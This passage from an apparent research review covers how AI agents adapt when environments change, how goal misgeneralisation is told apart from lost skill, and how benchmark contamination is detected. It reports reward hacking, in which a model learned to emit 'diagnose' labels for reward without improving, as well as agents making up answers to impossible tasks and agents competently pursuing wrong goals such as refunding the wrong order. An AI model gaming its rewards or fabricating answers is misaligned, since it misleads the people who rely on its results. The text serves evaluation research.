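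The gap can't exceed an agent's original success rate, so agents with similar gaps can lose very different shares of their successes. On Terminal-Bench 2, Kimi-2.6 and Mistral-Large-3 have gaps of 12.4 and 14.3 points. But Kimi-2.6 fell from 73.8% to 61.4%, losing a sixth of its successes, while Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, losing two thirds. A report should therefore always give both success rates alongside the gap.

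### Results for seven models

Each model attempted every task five times in the same harness. The table gives the success rates in per cent, original tasks first.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
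| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets, and the ranking also changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks and almost 13 points behind it on the changed ones. The same two models swapped places on Terminal-Bench 2, so the reversal is less likely to be a fluke. Someone who chose between them by their scores on the original tasks would have picked the one that did worse on the changed tasks.

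Singh and colleagues also point to GPT-OSS-120B, which beats Grok-4.20 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but loses to it on the changed ones. This reversal is weaker evidence because it depends on how long the models are allowed to reason before each action. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B at its default reasoning setting. At its highest setting, it scored 35.3% on the changed tasks, level with Grok-4.20, which ran without extended reasoning.

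More reasoning often helped, but not always. GPT-5.4-mini's score on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting and scored about four points lower at the highest. A fair comparison therefore requires reporting the reasoning setting as well as the harness.

### From noticing a change to dealing with it

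An agent might fail a changed task because it doesn't detect the change or because it detects it but can't adapt. Telling the agent what had changed was meant to help distinguish these causes. Singh and colleagues tested this only on the Endless Terminals pairs, where it recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The rest remained even though the agents had been told exactly what had changed.

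An agent given a sentence such as "the log files are in UTF-16" learns both that something is different and what the cause is, so we can't conclude that agents overlooked the change in 72% of their extra failures. To separate noticing from diagnosing, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts. An agent has *recognised* a change when it treats some result as unexpected, *diagnosed* it when it has identified the cause well enough to act on it, and *revised* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

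GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the problem in 78.5% of attempts and made a successful revision in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.5 nearly always solved the problem once it had recognised the change, so most of its failures were attempts in which it did not recognise it. Grok-4.20 missed the change about as often, and in another third of its attempts it recognised the change but failed to solve the problem.

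In two attempts at the server task, GPT-5.4-mini received the error "Operation not permitted". In one, it read the log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle, started the server without it and confirmed that the server responded. In the other, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got a server running. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed method in this way at least once in 40.7% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

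Changes that produce no error message are harder to notice. In one task, the agent must count the lines in some log files that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. In the changed version, the files use an encoding that puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search runs without an error but finds no matches. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. GPT-5.5, the stronger model overall, also treated the zeros as suspect in one attempt, but it repeated the search and reported that the words did not occur.

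The labels may be biased. GPT-5.5 assigned them and could see whether each attempt had passed, which may have influenced its judgement of what the agent understood, although it was instructed not to infer understanding from the result. It also labelled its own attempts along with those of other models.

### Training on changed tasks

If agents fail because training has taught them fixed routines, training on changed tasks should help. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to pass a task. Each training set had 8,000 tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks as a share of success on the original ones.

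| Training | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Gap (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20% |
| The same, plus predicting what the terminal will print | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49% |
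| The same, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training improved the model's performance on the original tasks but did not change the share of that performance it kept when the environment changed. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled that share without reducing performance on the original tasks. This improvement would not have been visible from the gap between original and changed tasks alone, which was 29.2 points before any training and 30.4 points after training on matched pairs.

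Training also improved when the agent had to state before each action whether it was executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding the model directly for such behaviour worked less well. One scheme gave extra reward when, after a failure, the model used a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried a new fix. The share of failures that the model followed with one of those labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. It had learned to produce the label and attempt a fix without getting better at finding the cause of the failure.

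AGNI made both the training and test tasks, so the model may have partly learned the kinds of obstacles GPT-5.5 tends to generate. Success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% on the changed TB-Lite tasks, which came from a different source but went through the same program.

### The gap is not a failure rate

An average gap of 30.7 points does not mean that an agent will fail 31 more jobs in every hundred once the world starts to change. Many ordinary software updates leave its usual method intact. If a fraction $q$ of the jobs in actual use involve a change as disruptive as AGNI's, the expected success rate is

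$$P_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,P_{\text{base}} + q\,P_{\text{novel}} = P_{\text{base}} - q\,\Delta_{\text{adapt}}.$$

With $q = 5\%$ and a gap of 30.7 points, the agent loses about 1.5 points. Nobody has measured $q$. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each of the 345 changes was, and 72% scored 4 or 5 out of 5. But a plausible change may still be rare, and GPT-5.5 had also generated the changes.

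The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers built the test sets. They sampled pairs from groups with small, medium and large effects on two weaker models, so a different mix of groups would have given a different average. Step 6 also excluded every change that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts, so the test sets may be missing the most disruptive solvable changes.

AGNI derived its changes from the habits of GPT-5.5, which could have made them less relevant to other models, so Singh and colleagues looked for commands that touched the changed part of the environment. Depending on the model and the task set, 90.7% to 99.0% of attempts at changed tasks included such commands, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided the changed part. The changes were thus relevant to all seven models. GPT-5.5's own results are harder to interpret. Every task had to be one that it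 could solve, which would tend to raise its score, but every change targeted a method that it or the reference solution relied on, which would tend to lower it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Finally, each pair contains a single change and the agent had at most 32 turns, so the results do not cover jobs in which several things change at once or jobs that last for days.

### Graded changes

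AGNI's changes vary in difficulty but are not arranged on a scale. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) arrange theirs from mild to deep in their OpenAgent tests, which use an artificial set of geography and calculation tasks. The mildest changes affect only names and wording. For example, a tool may be called "Tool_2A3D", so the agent has to learn its purpose from its description. At the next level, tools return unexpected responses, such as an empty reply or a notice that another tool has replaced this one. Deeper changes alter the plan, so an agent that used to call tool A before tool B must now call B first. At the deepest level, the agent has to apply its method to a new subject or recognise that the task has become impossible.

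One study compared two versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one trained to copy recorded solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The copying version relied on familiar tool names even when the description forbade using the tool, and it often continued with its plan after the environment pointed it to a different tool. The reinforcement learning version handled both situations much better. Both versions did badly when the order of the tools was reversed, even though the documentation stated the new order.

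Both versions also rarely refused impossible tasks. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the copying version answered as if nothing had happened, while the other often acknowledged the error and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers teaches a model that every problem has one. Impossible tasks need their own score because the correct outcome changes from an answer to a refusal. Counting them as changed versions of solvable tasks would break the first two conditions for a valid pair.

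Adding altered examples to the copying version's training shows that adapting to a redirection and refusing impossible tasks are largely separate abilities. When the extra examples contained only unexpected feedback, the loss of accuracy after a redirection to another tool shrank from 45.3 to 3.2 points, but the model still refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. When they contained only unrecoverable errors, the model refused 99.2% of impossible tasks, but its accuracy still fell by 36.5 points after a redirection. Trained on every kind of example, the model refused 99.6% of impossible tasks and lost only 5.3 points after a redirection, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. These results come from one small model in an artificial setting, but they are a good reason not to treat adaptability as a single number.

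### Linked versions of one environment

Real software goes through a series of versions, each built on the last. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) imitate this with ProEvolve, a program that represents a shop or an airline's booking system as a network of records and tools that lead from one record to another. The first update adds a capability, such as payment by instalments. The second adds shortcuts, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything she has bought. The third removes tools. Each update changes the network before the code, which keeps the records and tools consistent. The online shop alone has 50 such series, with 200 versions and 3,000 tasks.

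The measure of success is the share of a task's stages at which the agent obtained the required facts, whichever tools it used. GPT-5 reached 56% in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% with the shortcuts and 45% after the removal. After the removal, it also made 20.6 tool calls per task instead of 8.1, because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. All five models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may stop retrying missing tools sooner.

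Li and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to the updates, but their design only partly supports this. ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version from the tools available there, so the goals change along with the environment, and GPT-5's rise to 77% might mean that shortcuts help or that the new tasks were easier. They also compare every version with the original, although the last one contains all three updates. In that version, GPT-5 scored 11 points lower than in the original shop but 32 points lower than in the version just before the removal. To isolate the effect of removing tools, a tester could run the same tasks before and after the removal, using only tasks that are possible in both versions. Linked versions are better suited to testing whether an agent's notes from an old version help or mislead it in the next.

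### Silent changes in a long session

An agent that works for a long time comes to rely on what has worked so far. Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, to study this habit in people. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that schedule appointments. An agent has three groups of tools that do the same job under different names, but only one group is reliable at a time. The reliable group changes silently after turn 15. After turn 40, the session splits into three branches. In one, nothing changes; in another, the first group becomes reliable again; and in the third, the remaining group becomes reliable for the first time. The unchanged branch is an unusually good control because it has the same history as the other two.

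The table gives the share of turns after the split in which the agent completed the job, averaged over 16 sessions per model.

| Model | No change | Return to the first group | Switch to an untried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The switch does not account for all of the turns that gemini-3.5-flash-lite failed to complete, 61% of the total. The control shows that the model would have failed 20% of them without the switch.

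Despite its high scores, gpt-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls to the reliable tools after the switch to an untried group. In about half of the turns it called all three groups, so it usually reached the right one without working out which that was. This is harmless when the tools only look things up, but an agent that tried three refund tools might pay the customer three times. Ye then added a short instruction to reuse the tool that last worked and to switch groups after a failure. On a measure that multiplies the shares of calls to the reliable group across successive phases, gpt-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while mimo-v2.5 barely changed (0.13 and 0.15). For some models, then, the original result was due more to the lack of this instruction than to an inability to adapt.

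Business conditions can also change without an announcement. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, an agent can close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Only closing the books gives it an accurate picture of the company. The economy turns from favourable to adverse around months 40 to 60, and the simulation ends if the company runs out of cash.

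Eleven models survived to the end in only 16% of their runs, and most of the failures came in those months. Two finance professionals both survived because they had built up large reserves while money was easy to raise. They may have had an advantage, since they were possibly the same people as the experts who checked the simulator's accounts, who had the same years of experience. Model size did not predict survival. Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while a version with more than forty times as many parameters survived one.

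Han and colleagues conclude that current agents fail to anticipate such shifts. They may be right, but some agents might have gone bankrupt even if the economy had stayed favourable. GPT-5.4, for example, did nothing in 99% of its months and never survived. The test didn't run the same agents through the same 132 months without the downturn, so we can't tell how much the downturn contributed.

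## Telling lost skill from pursuit of the wrong goal

Suppose two agents have only seen refund tasks in which the customer wanted to return something from her latest order. Now a customer who bought a kettle and later ordered towels wants to return the kettle. One agent can't open older orders and gives up. The other finds her account, checks the delivery date and refunds the towels, in the right amount and to the right card. Both failures add the same amount to the adaptation gap, but the first agent lacks a skill it needs, while the second has kept its skills and used them to refund the latest order.

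The towel refund is an example of what researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the term for agents trained by reinforcement learning. After a change, such an agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be able to reach the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise the tester would blame the agent's goal for a failure caused by lack of ability. The grader is right to fail the agent here, unlike in the case of an unearned pass, but a fail alone doesn't explain why the agent failed.

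Pursuing the wrong goal can also do more harm than losing skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that took a wrong order, it steered around obstacles as well as before but followed the partner from penalty to penalty, although it could observe the penalties. Its score ended far below zero, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. In the shop, an agent that gives up wastes the customer's time, but one that refunds the wrong item also gives away money.

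### Tasks on which two goals agree

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state exactly when a task can't reveal which goal an agent pursues. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected reward of agent $\pi$ in situation $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the substitute. The situation is *non-distinguishing* if

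$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every best way to pursue the substitute is also a best way to pursue the intended goal. In a *distinguishing* situation, at least one best way to pursue the substitute does badly by the intended goal. Ten thousand tasks in which the customer returns something from her latest order are all non-distinguishing, so a perfect score on them is compatible with either goal.

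Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a matching limit for training. If two goals make the same behaviour optimal under all training conditions, a training method that accepts any capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

A few distinguishing tasks in a large test hardly change the score. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and each task scores between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ on average. With one such task in a hundred, it can still score 99%. A random sample may also miss these tasks. If one task in a thousand is distinguishing, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The tester therefore has to build them on purpose.

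### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues made this distinction with small neural networks that play video games. One of the games, CoinRun, belongs to Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically and that researchers also use to test whether agents have memorised levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

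The researchers measured two kinds of failure separately. In levels like those used in training, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which they treated as a lack of skill. In levels with randomly placed coins, they counted how often it reached the end without the coin, which they treated as pursuit of the wrong goal. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

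The agent's goal might have been to reach the end wall rather than to go right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

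In the first of two maze experiments, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. It still relied on location when the cheese's position in training varied within a small region around the corner, and did so until the region was quite large. In the second experiment, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Training had not separated colour from shape, so whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Reaching an object in a small maze is poor evidence of skill. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which repeated the experiment in smaller mazes, notes that even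 an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects in time.

In the keys-and-chests game, each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The wrong goal here, collecting keys, had been a necessary step toward the right one during training. Office tasks contain many such steps, and an agent might learn to close support cases whether or not it has solved them.

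Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal check of whether behaviour is directed at any goal. It compares how probable a trajectory $\tau$ is for a reward-seeking agent and for a "device" that follows a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives the prior weight of each goal $R$ or rule $d$. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a trajectory to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The researchers had constructed these trajectories to fit the categories, however, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

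### Scoring two goals and competence

A tester can get most of the same information from ordinary graders:

1. Write down the suspected substitute as precisely as the intended goal, so that a grader can check for either.
2. Build tasks in which the two goals require different final states, and make sure that the agent can reach both. Keep some tasks in which the goals agree.
3. Grade every attempt against both goals, and count the attempts that reach neither.
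4. Measure competence under the same changed conditions by removing the choice. In the shop, the customer can give the number of the order she means. This follows Shah and colleagues, who provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, is enough to make it do the task well.
5. Calculate what an agent that chose at random would score.

The table shows invented results for five refund agents, in per cent of attempts. Each customer has two orders. In the three middle columns, the customer wants to return something from the earlier order but does not give the order number.

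| Agent | Wants latest order: right refund | Wants earlier order: right refund | Wants earlier order: latest refunded | Wants earlier order: neither | Gives earlier order's number: right refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 92 | 3 | 5 | 94 |
| B | 95 | 8 | 86 | 6 | 93 |
| C | 95 | 9 | 4 | 87 | 11 |
| D | 95 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 10 |
| E | 95 | 47 | 47 | 6 | 93 |

The original test can't tell these agents apart, and a changed test that records only success would show B, C and D as equally bad. B can refund an earlier order but refunds the latest one instead, so it has the wrong goal and needs training examples in which the correct order isn't the latest one. C fails even when it has the order number, so the tester should look for whatever keeps it from handling older orders. D refunds the latest order even when the customer names another, which could be a fixed habit or could mean that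 it doesn't know how to use the refund tool on older orders. D does not count as goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' condition until the tester has shown that it can refund an older order.

E might follow the intended goal half of the time, but an agent that picked one of the two orders at random would get the same result. If each customer had five orders, random picking would be right only a fifth of the time, and the tester could distinguish between the two explanations.

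### How much training on distinguishing levels is enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used these scores to study how to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. They built three grid worlds modelled on the mazes and the keys-and-chests game, and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. They tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. Agents that did badly on this test still did well on ordinary levels and still reached the substitute goal, so lost skill does not explain their low scores. The substitute goal is hard to define in the keys-and-chests world, so there they counted the keys an agent carried.

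The standard training method, domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed mix. The alternatives look for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a search for high regret finds these levels without anyone having to identify the corner as the substitute goal. The PLR method replays the high-regret levels it has found, and ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. In theory, if the search is near-perfect and the reward is correct, an agent trained to minimise its worst regret can't misgeneralise badly on the levels the search covers.

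The results are thresholds, not a single percentage by which misgeneralisation fell. In two of the worlds, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods were robust at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

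Calculating exact regret requires a program that computes the best possible score for each level, which is feasible for a maze but hardly feasible for a shop. When ACCEL instead estimated regret from the best score seen so far, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests world, probably because agents there rarely reached a high score by chance. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL helped only if its edits could create them. Some trained agents also failed when the cheese was in particular places in a maze, even though they found it in most other places in the same maze. A shop test should therefore vary which earlier order contains the wanted item, rather than always using the one before the latest.

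### Evidence from language-model agents

Direct tests on language-model agents are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* adds that the evidence for checking a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that such checks detect a wrong objective over a long trajectory.

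*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a paired test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. In one training run, every factual question began with a label that looked like a reference to a web index but contained no information about whether a search was necessary. They then tested the agent on mathematics questions with and without the label.

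On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of attempts with the label and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so grading only the answers would hardly have revealed the change in behavior. An agent trained without labels searched only 1.4 percentage points more often when it saw one. The effect disappeared when the researchers added a penalty for every tool call that a language model judged unnecessary.

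Labels that suggested code had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues note that the agent had learned the search task well but had made little progress in mathematics, and they suggest that shortcuts form only for tools an agent has mastered. If that is right, better agents could be more prone to shortcuts, but the comparison rests on two tasks, only one of which the agent learned. The agent was also still trying to solve the mathematics problems. It had learned a bad rule for choosing a tool, but it was not pursuing a different goal.

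*Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift, had agents run investment portfolios with competing goals, such as low emissions and high profits. Their assigned goal switched during the simulation, and when asked about it afterward, agents that had drifted mostly named a mixture of the two goals. But an agent's stated goal may not match its behavior. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) ran eight models 30 times on each whole task and each of its subtasks, which gives a separate measure of competence. It excluded runs that a model did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, though, and some of those may have reflected lost skill.

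The small models that answered impossible tasks in the tests by Lv and colleagues may also have been pursuing the wrong goal, since "give an answer" and "give a correct answer" call for the same behavior on solvable tasks. None of these studies scores an agent on the intended goal, a named substitute goal and competence using the same tasks, chosen so that the two goals call for different behavior, so nobody can say how often current agents fail this way.

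### Objections to inferring goals from behaviour

Any finite record of behaviour fits many goals. An agent that refunds the towels might be pursuing the latest order, the cheapest item or the first search result. A tester can only partly resolve this, by adding situations where the remaining candidate goals would lead to different actions. The permeable wall was such a situation for "go right" and "go to the wall". Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as achieving that goal, and they make no claim about what the agent represents internally. That is enough for a shop, which needs to predict refunds. It also suggests a fair standard, that a goal attributed to an agent should predict its choices in situations the tester did not use to infer that goal.

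Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, applied such a standard to 108 maze agents, each trained to reach one or two coloured shapes. They gave every agent choices between 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and fitted a score $s$ for each object so that

$$\Pr(\text{A rather than B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' choices were thus consistent enough to treat as preferences, although nothing in training required this consistency.

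A stronger objection is that a language-model agent is given its goal in writing, whereas nobody told the coin agent about coins. A written goal does rule out many substitutes, so results from game-playing networks may exaggerate the danger. But training can still outweigh an instruction. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers each, and instructed it to give the result once it knew all the values. For 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Newer models probably follow instructions better, so this shows only that the failure is possible. Instructions also leave things out. "Handle this customer's request under the shop's policy" does not specify how to work out which order she means. A tester can measure how much these omissions matter by repeating the distinguishing tasks with the goal spelled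 out. If B then refunds the kettle, the shop can fix the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions.

The procedure also seems to require the tester to guess the substitute in advance. Good first candidates are features that all the original tasks share, such as the position of the order, its price or the wording of the request. The tester can vary these independently and see which one the agent's refunds follow. A regret search needs no guess, but some of the situations it finds are ones where the agent lacks skill, so they still need separate scores. The choices that Brown and Young recorded also revealed preferences without a prior guess. They found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem, so a substitute found in one experiment is a poor guide to the next. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second,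 so earlier training goals are worth including among the candidates. However, candidates are harder to list in a shop than in a maze, which contains only a few objects. If an agent's wrong refunds follow none of the features that the tester varied, the tester can report that it failed while acting competently, but not what it was pursuing.

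## Finding out whether the agent remembers the tasks

An agent that refunds the right kettle may have worked out which order the customer meant, or it may have seen the task before. *Contamination* means that test tasks or their answers have reached the system, in training or during the test. *Memorisation* is success that depends on having stored a particular task or solution, so the agent fails when the details change. Exposure doesn't always help, so a tester who finds contamination still has to show that it raised the score.

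In the kettle task, a model may have learned the correct order number from a web page in its training data that discusses the task. Even if the model has never seen the task, its developers may have tried thirty versions of the harness on the public tasks and kept the one with the highest score, which happens to include an instruction to open the second search result first. An agent with no prior knowledge of the task may also search the web for the customer's message during the test and copy the solution. Filtering the training data would not prevent that search, and a model that had learned the order number in training could still use it without an internet connection.

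### Memorised game levels

Researchers first measured memorisation carefully in video games, where they control what an agent sees in training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. They trained every agent for the same number of steps, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels that two kinds of neural network solved.

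| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents solved almost all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew. The small network's score on training levels fell while its score on new levels rose, so a test on training levels alone would have ranked highest the agent that had learned least about the game. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

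Procgen extends the method to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, restarting from the first level after each failure. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

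Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator shows whether it memorised its training levels, but not whether it learned a habit that works on every level the generator makes. The agents that ran past the moved coin had trained on 100,000 levels, more than enough to close the gap between scores on training levels and new levels in CoinRun. A tester has to change the game itself to find such habits.

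Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with old Atari games. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. In one altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Across about 30 alterations of 17 games, every type of agent they tested did worse than in the original games.

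The alterations might have made the games harder, so Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people on 15 altered games. After some practice, each person played the original for 15 minutes and then the altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the neural-network agent that coped best, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of them. The 15 games are not a typical sample, because the researchers picked ones in which most agents did worse and they expected people to do better. Everyone also played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, but neither point explains why agents did so badly at games that people found no harder.

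### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

The researchers knew what each of these game-playing agents had seen in training, but outsiders have to infer a language model's exposure to SWE-bench Verified from what the model can recall. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects, whose bug reports, discussions and fixes are online.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models were given only a bug report and had to name the file that contained the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Models could do fairly well on the outside projects too, so most of the 76% is not evidence of memorisation. The other 23 points could come from memorisation or from ordinary knowledge of the very popular projects that SWE-bench uses, such as where Django (a common framework for building websites) keeps its login code.

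Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models remembered particular tasks. Human experts split each problem description into pieces, revealed them one at a time, and checked whether the model's replies contained details it had not yet been given. Every model showed clear recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but that includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed. Each model recalled the repair code or details of the hidden tests on more than 18% of the tasks, and it is much less likely to have guessed those.

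The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI, which had created the Verified set in 2024, began the audit with 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138, and checked for functions that the description did not mention in 18.8%. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task.

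Flawed tasks like these can reveal memorisation, because an agent is unlikely to pass them without knowing something that is missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks without memorisation, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave very little room for real progress.

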